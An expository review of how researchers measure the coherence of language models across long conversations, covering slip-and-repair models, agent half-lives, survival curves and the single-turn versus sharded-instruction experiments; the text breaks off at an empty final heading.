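# Evaluating the coherence of language models over long conversations

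## What long-run coherence is, and why most tests are short

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Researchers mostly grade them one answer at a time, but long-run coherence is a property of the whole conversation. A conversation has it if, after dozens or hundreds of messages, the model's replies still fit what it and the user settled earlier.

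In an invented example, a woman asks an assistant to plan a birthday weekend in Lisbon for eight people, as a table with one row per half-day. In her second message she adds that one guest uses a wheelchair, so every place needs step-free access. The next seven exchanges go well and settle on a hotel, a museum, two restaurants and a budget. In her tenth message she asks where the group could watch the sunset on the last evening. The assistant recommends a rooftop bar, gives its opening hours and prices, and suggests arriving early to avoid a queue for the back staircase, which is the only way up. This answers the tenth message well but breaks the access requirement from the second, and a reader who saw only the tenth exchange would not notice.

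Long-run coherence has three parts. Consistency means that the replies don't contradict each other. If the assistant schedules the museum for Saturday morning, it shouldn't later write that the museum is closed on Saturdays. Structure means that the replies keep to the format, plan and constraints, which the rooftop bar did not. Goal-tracking means that the work still serves the user's purpose. It would fail if by the tenth exchange the assistant were writing a general guide to Lisbon that ignored the guests and the birthday. Coherence can fail suddenly, as with the rooftop bar, or through *drift*, a gradual departure from an instruction, persona, fact or goal set in an earlier message.

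*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys research on agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Its definition is stricter, requiring an agent's actions to stay consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". A transcript can't show what a model represents internally, so the three parts above are a more modest standard. But that standard should still allow the goal to evolve. If the guest with the wheelchair cancels in the eighth message, the bar becomes an acceptable choice. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, has a category for users who redirect their goals midway, and a fair test has to account for which instructions still apply.

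### What the model receives at each reply

A *turn* is one message and the reply to it, and a *session* is a sequence of turns that share a history. The *history* is the set of earlier messages that the model receives as input when it writes its next reply. A chat model keeps no memory of the conversation between replies, so the software around it sends the old messages again with each new one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless."

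*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn research, uses *q* for a user's message and *r* for a reply. When the Lisbon assistant writes its tenth reply, its input is (*q*₁, *r*₁, *q*₂, *r*₂, …, *r*₉, *q*₁₀). That reply, *r*₁₀, then becomes part of the input for the eleventh.

So part of what the model reads is its own earlier writing, the *self-generated history*. A tester can also replace this history with other text. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, a page for developers who use Claude, notes that the earlier replies in a request need not come from Claude. Much of the experimental work depends on giving a model a conversation it never had and asking for the next reply.

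The length of the history is also limited. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the *context window* as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. The limit is a million tokens for many current Claude models and 200,000 for others (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to the same page, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, well before it reaches the limit. As a session nears the limit, the software has to cut or condense the history. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one method, in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns. The model then no longer has the woman's own sentence about the wheelchair, only what the summary includes about it, if anything.

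### Episodic tests

A test can take the form of a conversation without checking for any of this. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, reviewed earlier multi-turn tests and called most of them *episodic*, meaning that each turn brings a subtask that relates to the previous ones but that a grader can score in isolation. As an example, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten-sentence German documents, either whole or two sentences at a time, and asked at each turn for an English version of everything so far. Neither model scored lower on the divided documents on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 on whole documents and 42.1 on divided ones, and GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. The model can translate each sentence separately, so it never has to combine what it learned at different turns. BLEU also misses much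 of what ties a document together, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge, so these scores don't show that the translations were equally coherent.

A test that resets between short tasks doesn't measure long-run coherence. A benchmark of school maths problems, for example, typically opens a fresh session for each question, so the model has no history to contradict. An episodic conversation does have a history, and the model may need the last message or two, but no score depends on several turns at once. The difference is one of degree, but an assistant could do very well on episodic tests and still recommend a route with stairs to a user who had said earlier that they use a wheelchair.

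Reinforcement learning, the study of training by reward, uses "episodic" differently. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) follows that usage and counts any run with a defined end as episodic, including tests in which an agent learns from one environment for 12 to 72 hours. Such a run can require a great deal of coherence, so only Laban and colleagues' sense of the word identifies the tests that don't require much.

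The best-known early multi-turn test is MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Each question has one follow-up, so every conversation is two turns long. One item asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14, asks for *f*(2), and then asks for an *x* at which *f*(*x*) = 0. Since *f*(2) is zero, a correct first answer also provides the second. MT-Bench was an advance in 2023, when the standard benchmarks mostly posed closed questions with short answers, but two turns are too few to show drift. Later tests are longer. MT-Eval, MT-Bench-101 and MultiChallenge test conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval test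 memory over long histories, and Vending-Bench simulates a business in runs that exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

### Why tests stay short

Most tests are short partly because long conversations are expensive to run. The model processes the entire history at every reply, so the work grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes a total of 1,500 tokens over two turns, 27,500 over ten, and about 2.5 million over a hundred. Discounts for repeated input lower the bill, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens again at each turn. By contrast, Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 short conversations for about $5,000, or about two and a half cents each.

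Human judges cost more than tokens. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people judge every model reply. Even with conversations of only about 11 messages, this took 153,578 labels for 800 conversations.

Branching is probably the harder obstacle. If one model offers two hotels at turn three and another asks about the budget, the user's next message can't be the same for both. A tester can *replay* a recorded session by running a new model on the old user messages, but those messages don't respond to what the new model writes and soon stop fitting the conversation. Branching also hurts repeatability. Laban and colleagues set the randomness of both the tested model and the simulated user to zero, yet the 90th and 10th percentile scores across repeated runs of the same task still differed by about 30 points out of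 100. When the whole task came in one message, the gap was 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for GPT-4o. They attribute the variation to early differences, as small as one token, that change the rest of the conversation.

The usual solution is to fix the history in advance. The survey by Li and colleagues calls such tests "static" and reserves "interactive" for those in which a model's reply changes what it sees next. In a static test by Subasic and colleagues, every model receives the same human-written conversation up to some point and writes only the next message, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in inputs. But no model has to continue a conversation that contains its own earlier mistakes. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the researchers checked the supplied histories and kept them free of assistant errors, and scores then stayed roughly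 level as the number of turns rose. They attribute this to the conversations being short for modern models and to the clean earlier replies serving as examples to imitate. That seems right to me for fixed histories, and it makes the level scores weak evidence about sessions in which the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

Short tests are also more likely to have a clear right answer, as a sum or a database query does. Whether an hour of planning went well is a matter of judgement, and even single messages can be hard to judge. In pilot studies, Subasic and colleagues found that annotators could tell whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently. Researchers who want to score long sessions cheaply often use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, and a *model judge*, a language model that scores the replies. Both need checking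 against people.

Short tests seem reasonable for everyday chat but are a poor match for work with agents. Subasic and colleagues report that dialogue datasets collected entirely from people average 9.3 turns and rarely exceed 20, and they regard much longer synthetic conversations as artificially inflated. (They count each message as a turn, so their own average of 11.29 turns is about 5.6 pairs of message and reply.) But the real multi-turn sessions behind *PersonaForge* (2026), a system for simulating users, averaged 99.3 tool calls, and the results of such calls are added to the history even when the user types nothing.

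### The person in the session

Suppose the woman in the example answers the tenth reply with "stairs?", and the assistant apologises and finds a terrace with a lift. The finished plan is now correct, so anyone who grades only the plan will credit the model with remembering a constraint that she had to remind it of.

*Human guidance* is the goals, corrections, reminders and approvals that a person supplies during a session. It makes it hard to infer coherence from almost any good outcome. The *slip rate* is the chance per turn that a session on track goes off track, and the *repair rate* is the chance per turn that a session off track gets back on. If a user's question gets a session back on track, that is a repair, but the earlier slip still counts. A session with an attentive user can therefore end well at a slip rate that would ruin a session without one.

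Corrections of this kind are common. In the PersonaForge data, users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions, most often because the assistant had lost context. This figure is rough because the researchers found the signals by matching a list of phrases. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat* is the "expert nitpicker", who holds a stable goal and meticulously corrects the output. A model judge gave 87.5% of *SWE-chat* sessions a success rating of 50 or more, but the rating doesn't measure how much of that success was due to the nitpickers. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents with a simulated user, reports the amount of correction separately from the result, since two agents may produce similar code after very different amounts of feedback.

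Even mechanical reminders help. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate all earlier requirements at every turn, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with everything in one message. Working with a person can also lower accuracy. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people working with a model against the model alone. With GPT-4o, the pair was less accurate on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the pair was less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Because the effect of human help varies this much, evaluators can't isolate a model's own coherence by subtracting a fixed amount from its score.

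### Four effects to keep apart

A *degradation curve* plots a model's score against the number of turns or steps. It can show how much worse a model does at turn 50 than at turn 1, but not why. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that, for long tasks in general, a lower success rate does not by itself identify the cause, because longer tasks may also contain harder individual steps. Even when difficulty is held equal, at least four different effects can lower the score.

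The information a model needs may be spread over several turns. A user might ask for a table in the first message, mention a wheelchair in the second and give a budget later, and the model has to combine all three. Models can fail at this even in a two-turn conversation, so the problem isn't one of length. The natural comparison is with how the model does when it gets the same information in a single message.

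Length alone may hurt a model's performance, whatever the text contains. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) tested this by adding irrelevant material to the history of programming tasks, and scores stayed close to those for a single turn. The conversations were short, though, so the result doesn't show what happens after hundreds of turns. Length can also be measured in different units, such as actions, minutes or changes to the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes in which all that mattered was the only two changes made to the outside world, a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person.

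A model may also react to its own earlier text. In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a user asks the model to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model carries over a setting from its previous code that causes a bug in the new code. To isolate this effect, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, kept the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a further condition, they repeated that word until the length matched the original.

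Finally, errors can accumulate in a document or a plan. If the rooftop bar goes into the Lisbon table and the assistant books taxis and dinner around it, later rows will be wrong even though each follows sensibly from the one before. The mistake will remain even if a new session starts with only the table and none of the conversation.

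## What a short test can and cannot imply about a long session

The simplest way to predict a long session from a short test is to assume that the model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that a single mistake ruins the session. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. The model has a 50% chance of getting through ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 at *p* = 0.999.

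These two models would score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, and a tester would need about a thousand questions per model to tell them apart reliably. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this arithmetic that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length a model can manage, so ever smaller gains in accuracy can keep the length growing exponentially. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for a pessimistic argument based on the same formula, that models which write one token at a time are doomed in long outputs because an error rate of 1% per token leaves only a 37% chance that 100 tokens are all correct. Sinha and colleagues call their version illustrative and state that it assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and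 the model never corrects itself.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to data from METR, a research organisation that measures task length by the time a person needs. He found that a constant chance of failure per human minute fitted the agents' success rates about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent reaches 80% only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

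### Adding repair

A conversation can recover, as the Lisbon session did when the woman asked about the stairs. Let *a* be the slip rate, *b* the repair rate, and *P*ₙ the chance that a session is on track after *n* turns. A session is on track after the next turn if it was on track and didn't slip, or if it was off track and recovered, so *P*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*P*ₙ + *b*(1 − *P*ₙ).

Over many sessions, the share on track stops changing once slips and repairs balance, which happens at *b*/(*a* + *b*). Any distance from that level shrinks by a factor of 1 − *a* − *b* at each turn. A session that starts on track begins at 1, which is *a*/(*a* + *b*) above the balance, and so

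*P*ₙ = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + (*a*/(*a* + *b*)) × (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ.

With no repair this reduces to (1 − *a*)ⁿ, which is the *p*ⁿ formula again.

Suppose two systems each have a 2% chance of slipping per turn. One never recovers, and the other has a 20% chance of recovering per turn. The last column below shows how many conversations per system, each scored once at the turn in that row, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

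| Turns | On track, *b* = 0 | On track, *b* = 0.2 | Conversations needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 98.0% | no number is enough |
| 2 | 96.0% | 96.4% | about 35,000 |
| 10 | 82% | 92% | about 180 |
| 100 | 13% | 91% | about 10 |

At turn 2 the systems differ only in the sessions that slipped at turn 1 and recovered at turn 2. With a slip rate of 0.02 and a repair rate of 0.2, that is four sessions in a thousand. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, so it would have almost no chance of detecting this difference. A short test mostly measures the slip rate, but the score at turn 100 depends mainly on the repair rate.

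A tester can measure the repair rate quickly by supplying a conversation history that already contains a mistake. On the next turn, one system has a 0% chance of recovering and the other has a 20% chance, so a few dozen conversations are enough to tell them apart. This works only to the extent that a model treats a planted mistake like its own and can repair an old mistake as easily as a new one.

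### Whose repair rate is it?

In most sessions, the repair rate depends on both the model and the user. Suppose the 20% repair rate comes mainly from an attentive user, and the model alone would recover at only 2% of turns. Without the user, the share of sessions on track after 100 turns falls from 91% to 51%, even though the model slips at the same rate.

*Drift No More?* (2025) uses a graded version of the same idea, measuring how far a model's behaviour diverges from a reference model's. It describes the change in divergence at each turn as a systematic bias plus a random disturbance, minus a term for reminders and other corrections. In its experiments, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of continuing to grow. The slip-and-repair formula also levels off, but a model can still perform poorly at a stable level.

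Users can push a model off track too. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine more turns. It fitted the same two-state model to the answers, with "correct" and "incorrect" in place of on and off track. With "Think again" on maths word problems, the fitted model's predictions for turn ten missed the real accuracy by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a control that asked Gemini the same question again each time, accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%, so most of the loss came from the pressure in the follow-ups rather than the number of turns.

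The long-run estimates need more caution. Under "Are you sure?", the fitted formula predicts that Gemini's accuracy will eventually settle at 25.8%, down from 41.4% on the first turn, but the lowest accuracy observed in ten turns was 36.4%. The decline may be slow, but ten turns can't confirm where it ends. The models tested are also small or old by now. The formula does help explain why GPT-4.1-nano instead improved by about two points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. It started at about 10%, and a model that is nearly always wrong has many more wrong answers to fix than right ones to lose when it changes its answers.

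### When the rates aren't constant

A model's error rate may rise during a session. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and at each turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step, but the best performer in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than its first-step accuracy suggested. Part of the decline in accuracy came from the models reading their own earlier errors. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied conversations under adversarial questioning, also found that the risk of an inconsistent answer varied over the conversation, and that abrupt shifts in the conversation were especially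 damaging.

Repair may get harder as well. In *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a test of reasoning over many rounds, models that had made an error were wrong again 65–70% of the time in the next round, and close to 100% of the time by the fifth. If the repair rate were constant, the figure would have stayed at 65–70%. Models may get stuck in their mistakes, or the easy cases may recover early, so that those still wrong after five rounds are mostly hard.

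Selection of this kind also affects studies of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 31%, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. These figures don't imply that agents never repair their errors, because runs in which an agent noticed and fixed a mistake probably succeeded, and the sample excluded successful runs.

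### When a constant rate looks like a falling one

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant slip rate appear to change. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 50 nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy and their average risk is about 1.1%. The agent seems to become more reliable, although the risk within each task never changed.

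This problem lies behind a disagreement over the half-life. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the task length for 50% success is four to six times the length for 80% success, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times. In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success at length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

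*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of this kind can't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Each task in METR's data has one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. A mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture in which every task gets riskier as it goes on. Ord raised the possibility of such mixing in a footnote to his original paper.

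Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two independent runs both get through length *t* equals the chance that one run gets through 2*t*. Because this holds for every task, it also holds for the average over any mix of tasks. If the rate rises within tasks, the matching length is shorter than 2*t*, and if the rate falls, it is longer. Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the matching length was reliably longer than 2*t*. It was reliably shorter for the five strongest models in an earlier release of the data, which would suggest that the rate rises. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

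I put more weight on Zhao's negative result than on the evidence for a rising rate, because the negative result is a fairly short piece of mathematics. The evidence for a rising rate depends on the assumptions that repeated runs are independent, which the data could test only weakly, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If long tasks don't behave that way, the evidence may only mean that they are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the derivation. Zhao's proposed remedy is to observe the same task at several lengths, which is possible when a session is scored at every turn.

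### Which turns and which slips matter

Errors may also cluster at a few demanding moments. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that a small number of key tokens account for most of the risk of error in a long text, while the others become nearly certain as the context builds up. Something similar seems plausible for conversations, since most turns in a planning session give the assistant no opportunity to forget the wheelchair. If only ten turns out of a hundred involve choosing a place, and each of those has a 2% risk of error, the assistant will respect the requirement throughout the session 82% of the time. Applying the 2% to all hundred turns would give 13%. A tester who reports only the total number of turns therefore omits how many of them put the requirement at risk.

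Some slips are also more serious than others, and the scoring rule has to reflect that. The two systems in the table have the same 13% chance of completing 100 turns without a slip. A test that counts only flawless sessions would score both at 13%, while a test of whether they are on track at the end would score them at 13% and 91%. For a draft itinerary the second score seems more useful, since a wrong opening hour does little harm if the assistant corrects it later. That score would be misleading for an assistant that pays for non-refundable rooms, because correcting the mistake later doesn't bring the money back. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no credit for self-correction, and that such credit makes sense where mistakes are easy to undo.

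### Statistics for a few long sessions

Long sessions produce many turns to score but little independent evidence. Suppose a tester runs the repairing system for ten sessions of 100 turns and checks whether it is on track at each turn. A slip lasts five turns on average, so neighbouring turns tend to get the same verdict. The 1,000 verdicts therefore estimate the share of turns on track about as precisely as 120 independent ones would. If the tester scores only the end of each session and nine out of ten are on track, the 95% interval for the share of sessions that end on track runs from about 60% to 98%.

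The bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, recomputes a score many times on random draws from the data. Drawing individual turns would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. *Benchmarking the Residual* recommends drawing complete tasks instead, so that correlated stages stay together. For conversations, the equivalent is to draw whole sessions.

Some sessions end before anything goes wrong, because the user finishes or gives up, or the tester runs out of budget. Statisticians call such a session *censored*, because it shows that the first slip came after the last observed turn but not when. Suppose 100 sessions begin, ten slip in the first ten turns, and 40 users then leave without having seen a slip. Of the 50 sessions that continue, ten slip by turn 20. Counting the 40 departed users as successes gives an estimate that 80% of sessions reach turn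 20 without a slip, and dropping them from the data gives 67%. The better estimate multiplies the survival rates of the two stretches, using only the sessions still under observation in each, which gives 90/100 × 40/50 = 72%.

Doing this calculation at every slip gives a *Kaplan–Meier curve*, the standard survival curve in medicine. It uses the censored sessions for as long as they lasted, and its slope shows when the slips occur. But it is reliable only if the people who left were no more likely to encounter a slip than those who stayed. If users leave because they sense that the conversation is going wrong, the curve will overstate how long sessions last without a slip.

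*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these methods to agents that can end an episode at any step by making a "claim", which counts as the failure. It treats agents that make no claim within 20 steps as censored. Besides the curves, it estimates the chance of a claim at each step among the agents still going, to distinguish models that fail early from those that fail late. It also reports the area under each curve, which is the average number of steps before a claim, up to 20.

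A curve of first slips can't show repair, because each session drops out of the curve at its first mistake. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead fits a model with several intermediate states to full records of agents' steps, including the transitions observed in censored runs before they stopped. It also tests whether the next state depends only on the current one. The fitted models predicted held-out data well for seven agent frameworks under controlled conditions, but the method hasn't yet been tried on raw records from standard agent benchmarks. A simpler option for conversations is to plot the share of sessions on track at each turn next to the curve of first slips. For the repairing system in the table, the two lines would be at 91% and 13% by turn 100, with the gap due to repair.

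### Why one length is not enough

A score at a single length can hide opposite trends. For example, one system might slip at 2% of turns and never recover, while another slips at 5% but has a 20% chance of recovering at each later turn. After one turn, the first has a 98% chance of being coherent and the second 95%. After ten turns they are nearly level, at 82% and 81%. After 100 turns the first has dropped to 13%, while the second is still at 80%. Tests at these three lengths would each support a different ranking, and only a degradation curve would explain why.

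Rankings do change with task length in real data. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks in four bands of length, with 23,392 attempts, and the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, 94.9%, but only 66.7% on the longest, where three other models scored at least 79.8%. Mistral Nemo fell from 53.5% to 12.1% between the short and medium bands and lost only four more points after that. A test at only the longest length would have shown its low score but not where most of the drop occurred. The bands contain different tasks, however, so these results are open to Zhao's objection that the long tasks may also be harder at each step. The decline also depends on the kind of work. On structured extraction, a graded score fell by only 0.03 from the shortest band to the longest.

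Curves of this sort are still uncommon. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) notes that most work on agents reports one overall success rate and rarely breaks it down by horizon. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that few benchmarks vary the horizon under controlled conditions.

A falling curve should also be compared with a baseline, because *p*ⁿ falls even when the later steps are no harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* proposes testing an agent on each stage separately, from a clean starting point, and multiplying the success rates to predict success on the whole task. If an agent makes each of four repairs to a program 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the shortfall needs another explanation, such as damage from its earlier edits or distraction by the growing history. The paper calls the natural logarithm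 of the ratio of predicted to actual success the *horizon residual*, which is about 1.41 here. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes that the multiplication treats as final.

The choice of starting points can change the result, since a clean checkpoint may reveal how to divide up the work or what a correct earlier solution looks like. The paper therefore recommends fixing the stages in advance and reporting whether the residual keeps its sign under other reasonable choices. On the coding benchmark SWE-Milestone, agents score about 80% or more when they begin each milestone from a clean copy of the code, while the best score on one continuously evolving codebase is 38.03%. The published scores haven't been multiplied along the chain of milestones, so it remains unclear how much of that gap is ordinary compounding.

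## Experiments that give the same task in one turn and in several

A low score at the end of a conversation may only mean that the task was hard. To rule this out, a tester can give a model the same task twice, once with all the information in a single message and once with it spread over several turns, and compare the scores. Laban and colleagues did this with 15 models in May 2025, and much of the later work reuses their material. Their conversations last only a few turns, so they provide little evidence about performance at turn 100.

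### Splitting an instruction into shards

The tasks come from ordinary single-message benchmarks. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split each instruction into *shards*, short messages that each carry one piece of information. The first shard always gives the overall aim, which here is to find out how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four give the fight with his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers after receiving the target will probably answer three hours, and has to replace that answer when the shard about the melting arrives.

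The main experiment has three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, it gets at most one shard per turn. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, cutting up and rewording the instruction can't be the reason.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user in SHARDED. It has the whole list of shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far, and rephrases it. The tested model gets no warning that the information will arrive in pieces. A classifier sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and only answer attempts receive a score. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out. This rule favours SHARDED, because a model can try several times and needs to be right only once. Because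 the conversation stops at the first correct answer, the test also can't detect whether a model would later abandon that answer.

The 600 instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. GPT-4o proposed the shards. The researchers discarded sets for which CONCAT scored less than 80% of FULL in trial runs, which is part of the reason scores in those two conditions are close. They then reviewed every remaining set by hand. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each condition.

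### A fall of 25 points, or of 39%

SHARDED scores were lower than FULL scores in all but one of the 88 combinations of model and task with published results. The table gives the mean across models for each task, calculated from those results. (Two models have no score for summaries.)

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
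| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table descriptions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Laban and colleagues report an average drop of 39% in their abstract and a fall from 90% to 65% in their introduction. The 39% is a relative fall, since each SHARDED score is on average about 61% of the matching FULL score. The fall from 90% to 65% is 25 points, or only 28% of the starting level. The published scores show a similar fall in points, but from a lower starting level. Table descriptions and summaries score low even when the task is given in one message, so the mean over all six tasks is about 66 for FULL and 40 for SHARDED, a fall of roughly 27 points, or about 40%. The levels of 90% and 65% are closer to what a strong model achieved on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where GPT-4.1 went from 94 to 63.

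CONCAT scores averaged about 95% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the fall. Rewording mattered more for the smallest models, which scored between 86% and 92% of their FULL scores.

Stronger models lost about the same share of their performance as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest FULL scores, kept 64.5% of its performance, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest, kept 62.5%. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did no better. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%. The type of task made more difference, since models kept about 70% of their score on maths problems but only about 41% on database queries.

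### Good runs and bad runs

Ten runs of the same instruction can give different scores. Laban and colleagues summarise the ten scores with three measures. *Average performance* is their mean. *Aptitude* is their 90th percentile, which represents a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the difference between a good run and a bad one. They calculate each measure for every instruction, then average across instructions.

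When the instruction was split across several turns (SHARDED) instead of given in one (FULL), aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, a good SHARDED run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one. Laban and colleagues conclude that models lose a little aptitude in conversation but much more reliability.

This conclusion partly reflects how the measures behave on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose a model always solves a problem when it is given in one message but solves it in only six out of ten conversations. Its average falls from 100 to 60, its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. By these measures, the model has lost only reliability, although most users would say it had become worse at the problem. The finding still shows that conversation rarely makes a problem impossible for a model that could solve it before.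 The failures look more like slips that happen in only some runs, such as an early guess that the model then builds on.

### Two shards are enough

Laban and colleagues tested whether the number of shards matters by splitting each of 31 instructions in seven ways, from two shards up to eight, and giving them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models were already much less reliable with two shards, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

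A degradation curve for this experiment would drop between one turn and two and then stay roughly level up to eight, so the fall is not evidence that coherence decays with length. The curve could still fall later, but the experiment used at most eight shards.

The translation experiment described earlier serves as a control. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse when they received a German document two sentences at a time, but on the four right-or-wrong tasks the same models lost 36% and 42% of their FULL scores. A tester who used only the translation task would have concluded that splitting a task over several turns does no harm.

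Laban and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to do worse over several turns when a task has three properties. The model has to write something rather than pick out an answer, the instruction contains several requirements, and each new requirement changes the whole solution. Translation lacks the last property. Jay's problem has it, because learning that snowballs melt changes the answer. Many real planning requests have it too, such as when a user mentions a wheelchair after the assistant has chosen the restaurants.

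### Restating everything at the end

Restating everything at the end of a conversation recovered only part of the lost performance, which suggests that the scattering of information doesn't fully explain the drop. In a condition called RECAP, Laban and colleagues ran a SHARDED conversation and then added a final user message that restated every shard. Across the four right-or-wrong tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 for CONCAT. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4 for CONCAT.

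The last turn of RECAP gives the model the same list as CONCAT, and the only difference is the conversation above it. GPT-4o recovers 17.5 of the 31.8 points it had lost, so the earlier conversation seems to account for the other 14.3. The cause might be the model's own earlier answers, the extra length, or both. Experiments that edit the model's earlier replies can separate these explanations, which RECAP can't do.

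Restating the requirements at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3, even though the last message in that condition also contains everything. One difference is that RECAP adds a turn, which gives the model another attempt. Laban and colleagues point out that RECAP is also less realistic, because software can't know in advance which message will be the user's last. They instead advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and to paste the result into a new conversation, so that the model has all the information without the old history.

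### What went wrong along the way

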